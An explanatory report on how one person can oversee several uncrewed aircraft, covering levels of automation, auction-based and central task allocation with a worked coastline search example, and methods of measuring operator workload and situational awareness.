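# Human oversight of many autonomous aircraft: how operator workload changes as autonomy increases

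## What it means for one person to oversee many aircraft

One person can oversee several uncrewed aircraft at once if software flies them, plans their routes and divides the work among them. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviewed research on unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs, or drones) when two American military types, the Predator and the Shadow, each needed a ground crew of two. The armed forces wanted one person to control several aircraft instead. Some delivery companies have since gone much further. *NASA Study* (Chancey and Politowicz, 2024) cites a ratio of one operator to 24 aircraft at one of them, Zipline. People in civil aviation call such arrangements "m:N", meaning that a few people (m) manage a larger number of aircraft (N).

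The operator is the person responsible for one or more aircraft in flight, whether that person sits on the ground or in another aircraft.

### From flying to supervising

A pilot who flies by hand corrects the aircraft continuously, which nobody can do for four aircraft at once. In supervisory control, a computer does the continuous steering while a person sets goals and steps in when needed. Much of the early thinking about this approach came from work on undersea vehicles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people on the surface could direct vehicles and mechanical arms at depth, and how much of the job a computer might take over.

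Cummings and colleagues describe the work as a set of nested loops. The innermost is motion control, which keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The next is navigation, which includes reaching waypoints, arriving on time and staying out of closed airspace. The outermost is mission and payload management, where someone has to judge what the cameras show and decide what to do about it. A further loop covers the health of the aircraft's engine and other systems, which a person checks only now and then.

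The outer loops depend on the inner ones, since an aircraft that is out of control cannot follow a route, and one that is off its route searches the wrong place. An operator who has to hand-fly therefore attends to the innermost loop first and has little attention left for anything else. Cummings and colleagues link numerous Predator crashes to operators who ran out of attention or focused on the wrong loop. In every simulation they compared, the researchers had automated motion control, usually without mentioning it. All UAVs already had the technology, and Cummings and colleagues saw the obstacle to using it as cultural, because some organisations still insisted that a person "fly" the vehicle.

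When software does the steering and most of the navigation, the operator still sets goals and limits, approves plans, monitors the aircraft, handles whatever the software cannot, and authorises actions that need a person's permission.

### Four aircraft and a coastline

For example, one operator might use four uncrewed aircraft to search 40 kilometres of coast for an overdue fishing boat. The operator marks the search area, excludes the airspace around a small airfield, and sets the fuel level at which each aircraft must turn for home. Software then handles task allocation (deciding which aircraft does which job, and in what order) and assigns each aircraft ten kilometres of coast. It also handles path planning, computing a safe and flyable route for each aircraft. The operator reviews the four routes, moves one further offshore because the tide is going out, and approves them.

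Little happens for six minutes. Aircraft 1 sends back a picture that the image software has marked. It shows a buoy, so the operator dismisses it. Aircraft 4 meets a headwind, and the software changes its arrival time without operator input. The coastguard calls to ask when the search will finish. The operator takes forty seconds to answer, and nobody is looking at the map during that time.

In the seventh minute, aircraft 3 loses oil pressure. The software proposes sending it home and splitting the rest of its stretch between aircraft 2 and aircraft 4. The plan is reasonable, except that aircraft 2 has just marked an orange shape among some rocks. The operator has not opened that picture yet, and the planning software does not account for unopened pictures. If the plan goes ahead, aircraft 2 will turn north and leave the shape behind. The operator has to notice both events and see that they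 are connected. The operator must then hold aircraft 2 over the rocks, give aircraft 4 all of the remaining stretch, confirm that the shape is a life raft, and authorise the drop of a survival kit, while aircraft 1 continues unwatched.

Chancey and Politowicz list the things that typically distract a supervisor from monitoring: trouble with a single vehicle, voice calls, text messages, assessing data and spatial planning. The coastal operator encountered nearly all of them in seven minutes and has no colleague to hand an aircraft to. Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025), from a meeting of government, industry and academic specialists, describes one remedy, a plan at NASA's Langley Research Center under which operators hand over an "unhealthy" aircraft so that one person can concentrate on it.

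Air force doctrine divides such work by a principle called centralised command and decentralised execution. One commander sets aims and priorities, and those dealing directly with events decide how to carry them out. Software now does some of both. It proposes how to divide the coast among all four aircraft, which is a commander's work, and aboard each aircraft it adapts the flight to the wind, which is execution.

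### Workload and situational awareness

Workload is the demand a task places on a person relative to their capacity, so the same four aircraft can be light work for a rested expert but heavy work for a tired novice. Overload is workload above the level at which performance is expected to suffer. That threshold depends on whether workload is measured by a questionnaire, a second task or a bodily signal. Average workload can be misleading. The operator on the coast had six easy minutes and one very hard one, but the mean over all seven would look comfortable.

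Situational awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. The human-factors engineer Mica Endsley set out these three levels in 1995, and the operator needs all of them in the seventh minute of the search. At level 1, perception, the operator notices the oil pressure and the marked picture. At level 2, comprehension, the operator understands that the new plan would move the aircraft that took the picture. At level 3, projection, the operator foresees that aircraft 2 will have left the rocks behind in a minute or so. Chancey and Politowicz point out that the levels need not come in that order, and a person can have one without the next. They cite a 2014 experiment by Gartenberg and colleagues in which students watched up to three vehicle videos, half of them with interruptions. The interrupted students scored significantly lower on comprehension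 but not on perception.

High workload harms situational awareness because tasks compete for the same attention. Low workload can also harm it, through boredom and complacency, as Chancey and Politowicz note, citing earlier work. When an operator reports low workload, the score alone doesn't show whether they followed the shift closely or stopped paying attention.

### Levels and stages of automation

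The level of automation is how much of a function the machine performs instead of the person. Sheridan and Verplank proposed a ten-step scale that researchers still use. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) later applied a version of it to decisions in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The table paraphrases that version and adds what each step would mean when aircraft 3 fails.

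| Level | What the computer does | On the coast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The operator redraws the routes alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | It lists every way to reassign the stretch |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It shows the best few |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It shows one plan, and the operator enters it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It waits for a click |
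| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It acts after 30 seconds unless the operator stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It reroutes the aircraft and reports |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | It reroutes, and the operator must query it |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform | It reroutes, perhaps without a message |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | It reroutes, and the operator has no part in it |

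At level 5, management by consent, the software proposes an action and waits for the operator's approval. At level 6, management by exception, it acts unless the operator vetoes the action in time. An operator who spends forty seconds on the radio to the coastguard therefore delays the plan at level 5 but lets it go ahead at level 6. From level 7 upwards the operator has no part in the decision, so Cummings and colleagues merge the top four levels into one.

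A single number cannot describe how automated a whole system is, because software may do nearly all of one function and hardly any of another. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore separate four stages that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying out the action. In the coastal example, the cameras and filters acquire information by picking out an orange patch. Classifying the patch as a probable raft is analysis, choosing which aircraft should stay with it is decision, and flying the circle overhead is execution. Execution is highly automated in this system, but at the decision stage the system only proposes an action.

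Designers can also set a separate level of autonomy for each task. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* (2005) defined separate levels for allocation, route planning, imagery analysis and weapon control, so an operator might leave route planning to software but keep control of the weapons. Describing an aircraft as "level 6" is therefore not very informative unless the function is also named.

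Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. An operator who no longer draws routes now has to read the routes that software has drawn and spot any that are wrong.

### Three meanings of "more autonomy"

Autonomy is the ability of an aircraft or its software to choose and carry out actions without a command for each one. "More autonomy" may mean that the machine does more of the work, that the machine rather than the person makes the final decision, or that one person oversees more aircraft. These changes often happen together, but each can happen without the others, and they affect workload in different directions.

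Suppose, as a made-up example for the coast, that each aircraft needs 40 seconds of the operator's attention every five minutes. Four aircraft then take up 53% of the operator's time. Better path planning cuts this to 20 seconds per aircraft, and the figure drops to 27%. The search service notices the spare time and assigns four more aircraft, which brings the figure back to 53%. With twelve aircraft it reaches 80%. Someone could truthfully report that the new software halved the operator's workload, left it unchanged, or raised it by half, depending on whether the operator had four, eight or twelve aircraft.

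Operators also face more faults as they oversee more aircraft. If each aircraft has a serious fault once in ten flying hours, an operator with four in the air faces one every two and a half hours, and an operator with twelve faces one every 50 minutes. Better route planning does not shorten the time it takes to resolve a fault.

Changing the final say from consent to exception saves the operator a click, but most of the effort was in reading the plan. A conscientious operator still reads it, now under a time limit. An operator who stops reading saves time but no longer oversees the decision. Chancey and Politowicz cite a principle from earlier research that the person who is responsible has to monitor the system that has the authority. Giving software the authority while leaving the operator responsible therefore adds some monitoring even as it removes some decisions.

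Published findings seem to conflict for the same reason. Cummings and colleagues compared simulations and found that the number of vehicles per operator rose with automation. One person managed one or two vehicles when handling navigation, mission work or both without help, and four or five when software helped with navigation and mission decisions, mostly under management by consent. The number rose to eight and twelve when software did all the navigation. But two of the studies they compared, by Ruff and colleagues in 2002 and 2004, found that higher levels of automation made performance worse with up to four aircraft, and that management by consent gave better results than management by exception. Aptima summarises work by Julie Adams of Oregon State University with the delivery company Wing, in which pilots responsible for 10 to 24 "nests", the company's drone sites, showed no major differences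 in workload or situational awareness, although they interacted with the system more often.

These studies tested different things, which is why their results can seem to show that autonomy helps, that it hurts, and that the number of aircraft hardly matters. Ruff and colleagues tested who should have the final say. Adams varied how much each pilot had to oversee in an operation where software already did most of the flying. In the comparison by Cummings and colleagues, the machine's share of the work and the number of vehicles rose together.

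That comparison is also less exact than its neat progression suggests. Cummings and colleagues assigned the levels of automation afterwards, to studies designed to answer other questions, and the original researchers had generally relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable. The simulations with eight and twelve vehicles involved fast, one-way weapons, which leave operators little time or fuel to intervene. In the simulation with twelve, the most in the comparison, software fully controlled the steering and navigation of Tomahawk missiles, but mission decisions remained at management by consent, so operators still had to approve what the software proposed.

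## How software assigns tasks and plans routes for many aircraft

An operator could divide a coastline among four aircraft by eye, but the number of possible plans grows much faster than the number of aircraft. Three aircraft can share four places, visited in any order, in 360 ways. Four aircraft have about a billion possible plans for ten places and more than four billion trillion for twenty. Software chooses among these plans for the operator, turns each aircraft's share into a route it can fly, and repeats both steps whenever something important changes.

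### One planner for the whole team

A central optimiser is a program, usually at the ground station, that collects data on every aircraft's position, fuel and equipment and searches for the most efficient overall plan. A common version minimises the total length of all routes, while assigning each task to exactly one route and ensuring that no route needs more fuel than its aircraft carries.

Minimising the total distance flown saves fuel, but a search service that needs to finish quickly would rather minimise the longest single route, because the search ends only when the last aircraft finishes. This choice can change the plan considerably. In *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (Rodriguez, Koenig and colleagues, 2026), exact solutions for the smallest total distance left some robots idle.

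Exact solutions also take a long time to compute. Solvers can discard whole groups of plans without examining each one, but no known method is fast on every large problem of this kind, so Rodriguez and colleagues kept their main comparison to teams of 20 or fewer.

Many planners therefore produce a good plan quickly instead of searching for the best one. Calvo, Silano and Capitán (2022), in *Mission Planning and Execution in Heterogeneous Teams of Aerial Robots*, built one for drones that help crews on high-voltage power lines. A worker requests an inspection, a safety watch or a tool delivery by hand gesture. The ground planner then gives each task to the drone with the lowest score, which is the sum of three parts: how poorly that type of drone suits the job, how far it has to travel, and a penalty for interrupting its current task. The planner also schedules recharging, and can split an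 inspection in two so that a drone recharges halfway through. Calvo and colleagues tested the system in simulation.

A central planner has information about the whole team, so it can enforce team-wide limits. But it needs a working link to every aircraft, and if the planner fails, all planning stops. Calvo and colleagues consider central planning the better choice for a team of limited size with reliable communications and strict safety rules.

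Estimating an aircraft's cost for a task can also be slow if it means planning a realistic route for every combination of tasks. *Varying Bundle Size Reactive Multi-Task Assignment using Selective Cost Estimation* (2026) describes a compromise in which each vehicle estimates its own costs and a central program then picks task lists that do not overlap.

### An auction among the aircraft

The aircraft can also divide the work themselves. Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, introduced the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which later researchers have widely used as a baseline. Every aircraft runs the same program, without an auctioneer, and records the highest bid it has received for each task and which aircraft made it.

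The algorithm alternates between two steps. In the first, each aircraft builds an ordered list of tasks, called a "bundle". Its bid for each available task is the amount that task would add to its score, given the tasks already on its list. It adds the task with the largest bid, provided the bid beats the highest one on record, and repeats this until the list is full or it cannot win any more tasks.

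In the second step, neighbouring aircraft exchange their records, and the highest bid for each task wins. An aircraft that loses a task removes it and every task it added afterwards, because it calculated those later bids assuming it would fly to the lost one. The aircraft then rebuild their lists, and the process ends when no list changes.

Choi and colleagues proved that the aircraft reach a conflict-free assignment with a total score at least half the best possible. The proof requires diminishing marginal gain, which means that a task never becomes more valuable to an aircraft when other tasks are added to its list.

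An auction can lose nearly half the possible score. Suppose each aircraft can take only one task. Aircraft 3 would score 10 at the harbour and 9 at the rocks, while aircraft 4 would score 9 at the harbour and nothing at the rocks. Aircraft 3 wins the harbour, which leaves aircraft 4 with only the rocks, so the total is 10. Sending aircraft 3 to the rocks and aircraft 4 to the harbour would have scored 18.

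### The coastline auction, worked by hand

In the fishing boat search described earlier, aircraft 1 is busy with the buoy, and the operator wants the other three to check four places where the boat might have come ashore. The table gives each aircraft's distance from each place in kilometres. The figures in brackets are positions along the coast, so the distance between two places is the difference between their positions.

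| | Rocks (km 17) | River mouth (km 20) | Harbour (km 27) | Headland (km 32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft 2 (km 12) | 5 | 8 | 15 | 20 |
| Aircraft 3 (km 23) | 6 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Aircraft 4 (km 38) | 21 | 18 | 11 | 6 |

Each place is worth 30 points, minus one point for every kilometre the aircraft has flown by the time it arrives. Each aircraft may list at most two places. To simplify the arithmetic, each new place goes at the end of the route, whereas the full algorithm tries every position. This scoring meets the condition because flying somewhere else first can never make an aircraft arrive sooner.

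In the first round, aircraft 2 bids 25 for the rocks. The river mouth is 3 kilometres from the rocks, so aircraft 2 would reach it after 8 kilometres and bids 22 for it. Aircraft 3 bids 27 for the river mouth and then 24 for the rocks. Aircraft 4 bids 24 for the headland and then 19 for the harbour.

The aircraft exchange bids. Aircraft 2 keeps the rocks, by 25 to 24, and loses the river mouth, by 22 to 27. Aircraft 3 now has only the river mouth, which leaves it a free slot. From the river mouth it would reach the harbour after 10 kilometres, so it bids 20, which beats aircraft 4's 19. In the next exchange aircraft 4 gives up the harbour. After that no aircraft can improve on a bid, so the auction ends with aircraft 2 at the rocks, aircraft 3 at the river mouth and then the harbour, and aircraft 4 at the headland. The total is 25 + 27 + 20 + 24 = 96.

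A central optimiser would find 97 by sending aircraft 3 straight to the harbour and letting aircraft 2 continue from the rocks to the river mouth. The auction misses this plan because aircraft 3 starts with the river mouth, its own best option, and no bid accounts for how much that choice worsens the team's result.

One point in 97 hardly matters, but the gap can be much wider under a different scoring rule. Suppose the aim is to minimise the total distance flown. Aircraft 4 would fly 11 kilometres to visit the harbour alone, but the harbour adds only 5 kilometres if the aircraft is already going to the headland. Another task on the list has made the harbour more attractive, which breaks the condition for the guarantee.

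Rodriguez and colleagues measured the loss in this harder case by comparing the bundle algorithm with exact solutions in 4,000 random worlds, using teams of 5 to 20 robots that could all communicate with one another. The optimal distance was typically 81–84% of the distance the robots travelled under the algorithm, so they went roughly a fifth further than necessary. With a new version, in which robots bid for groups of neighbouring tasks, the figure was about 97%.

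### When an aircraft drops out or goes silent

Aircraft 3 loses oil pressure before it reaches the river mouth. If it can still transmit, it withdraws its bids and turns for home. Aircraft 2 adds the river mouth with its earlier bid of 22, aircraft 4 adds the harbour with 19, and the total falls from 96 to 90. This is the plan the operator saw in the seventh minute of the search.

An aircraft that stops transmitting is harder to handle. If aircraft 3 goes silent, its bids of 27 and 20 stay in the others' records. Aircraft 2 cannot beat 27 and aircraft 4 cannot beat 20, so both places remain assigned to an aircraft that may never arrive. The software therefore needs a time limit after which it deletes a silent aircraft's bids. But aircraft 3 may have lost only its radio and still be flying as planned. If so, deleting its bids sends a second aircraft to the river mouth, and neither can warn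 the other.

Calvo and colleagues gave each drone a fixed response to a lost link. Onboard software clears the drone's task list and sends the drone to its charging station, while the ground planner reassigns its tasks to other drones. The planner can therefore treat a disconnected drone as returning to its station. A timer stops very short dropouts from triggering a new plan.

Losing some messages is more common than losing a link, and it also leaves old bids in the records. In *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments*, Johnson, Ponda and colleagues worked on a version of the bundle algorithm that does not require aircraft to exchange bids in step. In *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications*, Lott and Honary (2026) tested this asynchronous type with four simulated robots and ten targets, varying the number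 of tasks each robot could list. With perfect communication, raising the limit from one task to twelve cut the team's total travel by 19% but made the longest single route 46% longer, because fewer robots did more of the work.

When Lott and Honary then dropped a quarter of all messages, the task limit that minimized total travel fell from twelve to two. Keeping the limit at twelve increased total travel by 14% and the longest route by 30%. They suggest that longer lists leave more outdated commitments for the robots to sort out. A setting chosen on a clear radio channel can therefore be wrong on a poor one, and an operator could not easily tell this from the finished plan.

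### From goals to flyable routes

Software must turn an assignment such as "river mouth, then harbour" into a route that avoids the airfield, hills and other aircraft. The route must also leave room for turns, because the aircraft cannot turn on the spot. A simple path planner divides the map into cells, blocks off closed cells, and searches for the most efficient chain of open cells to the goal. That works for a fixed map, but other aircraft move and winds change, so larger systems split the job into layers that run at different speeds.

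Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, describe a layered planning system that the American company MSBAI built for teams of uncrewed aircraft. A slow planning layer chooses the team's general course of action, the target area and each aircraft's role. A faster layer turns that choice into a command for a short stretch of flight. Below that, a navigation layer estimates where the aircraft is, carries out the command and reports any deviation.

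One method for planning the short stretches is a form of model predictive control. The computer generates many possible sequences of manoeuvres, predicts where each would take the aircraft, and penalises each for missing the goal, wasting effort, flying roughly or coming too close to something. The aircraft carries out only the first step of the chosen sequence, then the computer plans again from the aircraft's new position.

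Fixed rules apply across the layers. They rule out an option if too few aircraft are still flying or the radio links are too poor to carry it out. They also keep the team on an option for a minimum time to prevent repeated switching, and require a preset fallback if no normal option is allowed.

A hard limit of this kind removes any route that breaks it before the planner compares the options, while a penalty only counts against the route. For example, if passing close to another aircraft adds 50 points to a route's penalty and the detour that avoids it adds 60, the planner chooses the close pass because its total is lower.

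### Where the operator comes in

Operators give the software their goals as tasks and scores. In the system by Calvo and colleagues, for example, adjustable weights determine which request the planner handles first. No-fly areas and minimum fuel levels should be hard limits, so that no score can justify, for example, crossing an airfield. The operator usually approves the plan after the software has completed it and before any aircraft acts on it.

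In the coast example, the operator can act on information that the software's scoring leaves out. With aircraft 3 gone, the software's 90-point plan sends aircraft 2 to the rocks and then to the river mouth. The operator has seen the orange shape, which could be a life raft, and so holds aircraft 2 over the rocks and raises aircraft 4's limit to three places. Aircraft 4 now reaches the headland, harbour and river mouth after 6, 11 and 18 kilometres. The operator's plan scores lower, at 80 points, because the scoring has no entry for a possible life raft.

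Operators also receive new plans they did not ask for. The planner by Calvo and colleagues reconsiders the assignment whenever a drone finishes a task, a new task arrives, someone changes an existing task, a drone disconnects or reconnects, or a battery fault leaves too little power to finish. If each new plan needs approval, an operator with a larger team has more plans to read. The penalty for interrupting a task, the short-dropout timer and the minimum time in GURU reduce the number of changes, but they sometimes leave in place a plan that is no longer the best.

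### Learned controllers and the GURU results

Engineers can write the fast layer by hand or train it. Grosvenor and colleagues trained a neural network over many simulated missions using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and reward. They used centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, a second network judges the aircraft's choices and may see the state of the whole simulated world. In flight, that network is not used, and each aircraft acts on its own observations, the messages it receives and the information it has stored.

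The machine-learning pattern of centralised training with decentralised execution has little in common with the air force principle of centralised command and decentralised execution, despite the similar name. The central part of the machine-learning pattern is used only for training, before take-off, whereas a military commander stays in command during the operation.

The simulated missions set a "Blue" team against an opposing force, with limited radio range, lost messages and areas where radio or satellite navigation failed. A mission counted as a success if at least half of the Blue aircraft reached the objective. The network was given the team's course, such as a direct approach or a left flank, and learned to follow it.

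Most of the network's improvement came late in training. On 256 simulated worlds not used in training, its success rate was 0 at an early stage, 0.008 at a middle stage and 0.484 at the end, so a test at the middle stage would have suggested that the method barely worked. On a second set of worlds, the final network's success rate was 0.434.

In a separate comparison between two later versions, success rose from 0.561 to 0.695, and slightly more of the Blue aircraft survived. The share of worlds with a collision also rose, from 0.021 to 0.039. The prototype penalized plans that brought aircraft too close together but did not rule them out, so collisions could increase while mission performance improved. Grosvenor and colleagues say that the result is not a general gain in safety, and that the next step is to make separation a hard limit that an independent program checks.

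Grosvenor and colleagues also ran up to 200 aircraft in each simulated world to test computing speed, so the success rates are not evidence about teams of that size. They conclude that the layers can move a person from controlling aircraft to setting goals and limits. The tests show that software can fly the missions unsupervised, though with collisions. No human operator took part, so the tests did not measure the workload of supervising the aircraft.

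### Orders in plain language

All of these planners need goals in a form a computer can use, usually menu choices, map clicks and numbers. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can translate ordinary sentences into that form. Most of this work has involved one aircraft at a time. *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (2025) lists planning for a single aircraft as the most common use it surveyed, at 39%.

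*UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to teams of up to five simulated drones. The operator writes one sentence, for instance that some houses need checking because one may be on fire. A language model at the ground station identifies what to inspect, marks up to 15 points on an old aerial photograph and shows them to the operator. Ordinary software then divides the points among the drones to keep the longest route short, and a small model designed to run on board checks the camera pictures for signs of the incident.

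Sautenkov and colleagues use a fixed program, rather than a language model, to compute the route geometry. They made this change after a prototype let the language model write the route code, and one model rescaled the coordinates without warning, which shifted every route. GURU, by Grosvenor and colleagues, similarly restricts the language model's role. The model may translate a person's intent and help review evidence, but it makes no safety decisions.

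In simulations with three different language models, the drones found the incident in 244 of 255 missions (96%). In five of the eleven failures, the language model had put no point near the incident, so no drone flew over it. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but the onboard model did not detect it. The operator could in principle catch the first kind of failure by checking the points before launch, but has little chance of catching the second.

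Average flight time fell only from 505 seconds with one drone to 363 with five, roughly following the formula 332 + 174/N seconds for N drones. The 332 seconds are mostly the trip out and back, which every drone has to make however the team divides the work. Under this formula, adding a second drone saves half the time that any number of extra drones could save.

The operator types the same amount whether there is one drone or five, but still has to check the pictures. A typical mission returned 37 pictures, and the share that showed the incident ranged from 57% for wildfires to 95% for oil spills. At ten seconds a picture, which is only a guess, checking them would take about six minutes, as long as five drones took to fly the mission. Sautenkov and colleagues tested no operators, and they present their remarks on workload as hypotheses. Their simulation also had no wind, battery limits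 or obstacles.

Route planning for larger aircraft must also account for airports and flight rules. Brinton (2025), in *Next-Generation LLM for UAV*, reported a system that turns a written instruction into a flight path in under three seconds. It succeeded on more than 97% of medium- and long-range missions over 2,000 pairs of American airports. This success rate measures the software's translation and planning, so it does not show whether a person could spot the few plans that were wrong.

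The US military is paying for the same kind of tool. In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit opened a prize challenge worth up to $100 million for an "orchestrator" that turns a commander's speech, text or touch into instructions for mixed groups of uncrewed vehicles (DIU, 2026). The guidance for companies, quoted in Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026), includes sample orders such as "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left". Another order tells vehicles to hold position and save battery unless a threat crosses a named line. The software has to apply that condition correctly later, perhaps when the operator is out of contact.

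The guidance requires the system to work over an unreliable link and to show accurately what the vehicles can receive and what they are doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control". In November an officer on the programme said the work would cut operator workload, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The department had not yet published results and said it would do so when the challenge ends.

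## How workload and situational awareness are measured

Researchers can measure workload by asking operators about it, giving them a second task and seeing how well they do it, timing how long they are busy, or recording signals from their bodies. These methods often give different results.

### Asking the operator afterwards

The most common questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which NASA describes as the "gold standard" for measuring perceived workload. *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (Hart and Staveland) drew on 16 experiments in which people rated ten factors related to workload. The index has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) surveyed 550 studies that had used or reviewed it.

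The operator rates each scale from 0 to 100. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a high number means the operator thinks the job went badly. The operator then looks at all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a scale is picked becomes its weight. The operator who searched the coast for the fishing boat might answer like this:

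| Scale | Rating | Times picked | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Frustration | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | 960 |

Dividing 960 by 15 gives a weighted score of 64. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) notes that researchers often skip the weighting. The plain average of the same six ratings is 48, so two studies could report scores 16 points apart for identical answers.

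The weighting also has faults. Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues point out in *Weight watchers* that an operator who has to choose one scale from every pair cannot rate two scales as equally important. A scale the operator never picks, like physical demand here, drops out of the score. *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), the HRI Scale Database's review of the original publication, found a test of validity (whether the index measures what it is meant to) but no measure of reliability (whether it does so consistently).

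Researchers usually hand out the questionnaire at the end of a session, so the operator has to rate the whole session from memory. In the coastal example, six quiet minutes and one frantic minute would get a single score.

### Asking during the task

Short ratings given during the task depend less on memory than ratings given afterward. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, collected them in a military field exercise. About every ten minutes, an experimenter asked the person commanding the robots to rate five kinds of load, plus stress and fatigue, from 1 to 7. To interrupt less, the experimenter eventually said only the commander's name and a word such as "cognitive".

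Ten minutes is a long gap between prompts, and operators are hardest to prompt when they are busiest. On one windy shift, a distraction prevented the only prompt due during a peak in estimated workload.

The method of converting ratings to a 100-point scale also affects the scores. In the field exercise, a rating of 1 became 1 and a rating of 7 became 100, so a 2 became about 18. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024), a study of Wing's delivery pilots, divided each rating by seven, so a 2 became about 29 and the lowest possible score was about 14. The Wing study also weighted all kinds of load equally, whereas the field commanders chose their own weights. One commander gave visual load 35% of the total and the other gave it 20%.

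### Spare capacity and busy time

A secondary task measures how much attention the main job leaves spare. The coastal operator might have to press a key at every tone. If the operator responds within half a second during quiet minutes but misses most of the tones once aircraft 3 loses oil pressure, the main job is taking nearly all their attention. The result is objective, but the extra task adds work, and a sensible operator may ignore it. A task built on tones may also miss an overload that is mainly visual. One remedy is to time something the operator has to do anyway, such as answering messages. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) notes that performance-based measures are hard to standardise because different tasks have different measures of performance.

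Researchers can also calculate the share of time the operator is busy. If the operator spends three minutes of a seven-minute search reading plans, opening pictures and talking on the radio, that share is 43%. Deciding what counts as busy is difficult. Wing's pilots averaged about 230 recorded interactions in each hour-long trial. If each interaction took three seconds, which is only a guess, the pilots were busy for 19% of the hour. Yet their eyes were on the four displays for nearly 80% of the viewing time that the eye tracker recorded. A log of clicks leaves out most of the work when the job is mostly watching, and eye tracking can't confirm that operators are thinking about what they look at.

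### Estimating workload from the body

Adams's group at Oregon State University has developed an algorithm that estimates workload from wearable sensors without interrupting the operator. It estimates each kind of workload separately, because an operator with too much to listen to needs different help from one with too much to look at.

| Kind of load | Signals in the field exercise | Added in later versions |
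|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Heart rate, heart-rate variability, noise | Pupil size, blinks |
| Physical | Heart rate, breathing rate, posture | Arm movement, muscle activity |
| Speech | Speaking rate, loudness, pitch, voice activity | Further features of the voice's sound |
| Auditory | Noise | Further features of the sound |
| Visual | None | Pupil size, blinks, where the eyes rest and jump |

For each signal, the software takes the last 30 seconds and calculates the mean, the variance and two measures of whether the signal is rising or falling. A separate neural network for each kind of load estimates that load from these numbers. The software then combines the estimates with equal weight into an overall score, normally between 0 and 100, and repeats the process every five seconds. In the field exercise, a score of 60 or more counted as overload and 25 or less as underload (too little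 to do).

The networks' training targets came from a task-modelling program called IMPRINT Pro. A researcher lists each task with its start and stop times and gives it a load value (4.0 for speech during a conversation, for example), and the program adds up the values over time. *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (Giolando and Adams, 2025) calls the results "pseudo ground truth". The sensor-based estimates therefore approximate the workload that IMPRINT Pro calculates for the situation, which may differ from how close the person is to making mistakes.

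Adams's group derived the overload and underload thresholds from the algorithm's earlier results and from models of light, normal and heavy work. The overload threshold of 60 matched the one already in IMPRINT Pro. IMPRINT Pro has no underload threshold, and the group used 25 in the field exercise but 20 at Wing. An operator with a score of 61 has an estimated workload that resembles modelled heavy work, but has not necessarily begun to fail.

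A single score above 60 may also be a passing fluctuation. In *SAHRTA*, Heard, Fortune and Adams (2020) built a system that took over tasks when the operator was overloaded. They required three overload estimates in a row so that the automation would not keep switching on and off. The system could also act when it predicted poor performance. Giolando and Adams predicted workload up to four minutes ahead. In a laboratory task with 64 participants, their predictions correlated moderately with the modelled values.

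Stress can distort the estimates because it also raises heart and breathing rates. In the field exercise, one commander's estimated physical load reached the overload range even though they were not moving enough to explain it.

### When a sensor is missing

The field commanders wore virtual-reality headsets that left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues could not measure visual load. Instead, they used an average value from an IMPRINT Pro model of one person supervising a single large aircraft. They did the same for speech on shifts without usable recordings. They then added the measured and substituted values, divided the total by 70.4, the highest overall value in that model, and multiplied by 100. For example, if the measured values added up to 24 and the substituted values to 10, the score would be 34 ÷ 70.4 × 100, or 48.

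The noise meter also kept cutting out. Five shifts had good readings, but these made up only 22% of the data from those shifts. The researchers replaced the bad readings with random values centred on the average of the good ones, about 61 decibels.

These substitutions keep the total on a familiar scale, but a fixed value for visual load cannot rise when the commander has too much to look at. The fixed value also raises the lowest scores, which makes underload harder to detect.

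### Testing what the operator knows

Situational awareness is easier to check against facts than workload is, because an operator's belief about an aircraft is either right or wrong. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), developed by Mica Endsley, the experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks the operator what is happening and what will happen next. The experimenter then compares the answers with the simulator's records.

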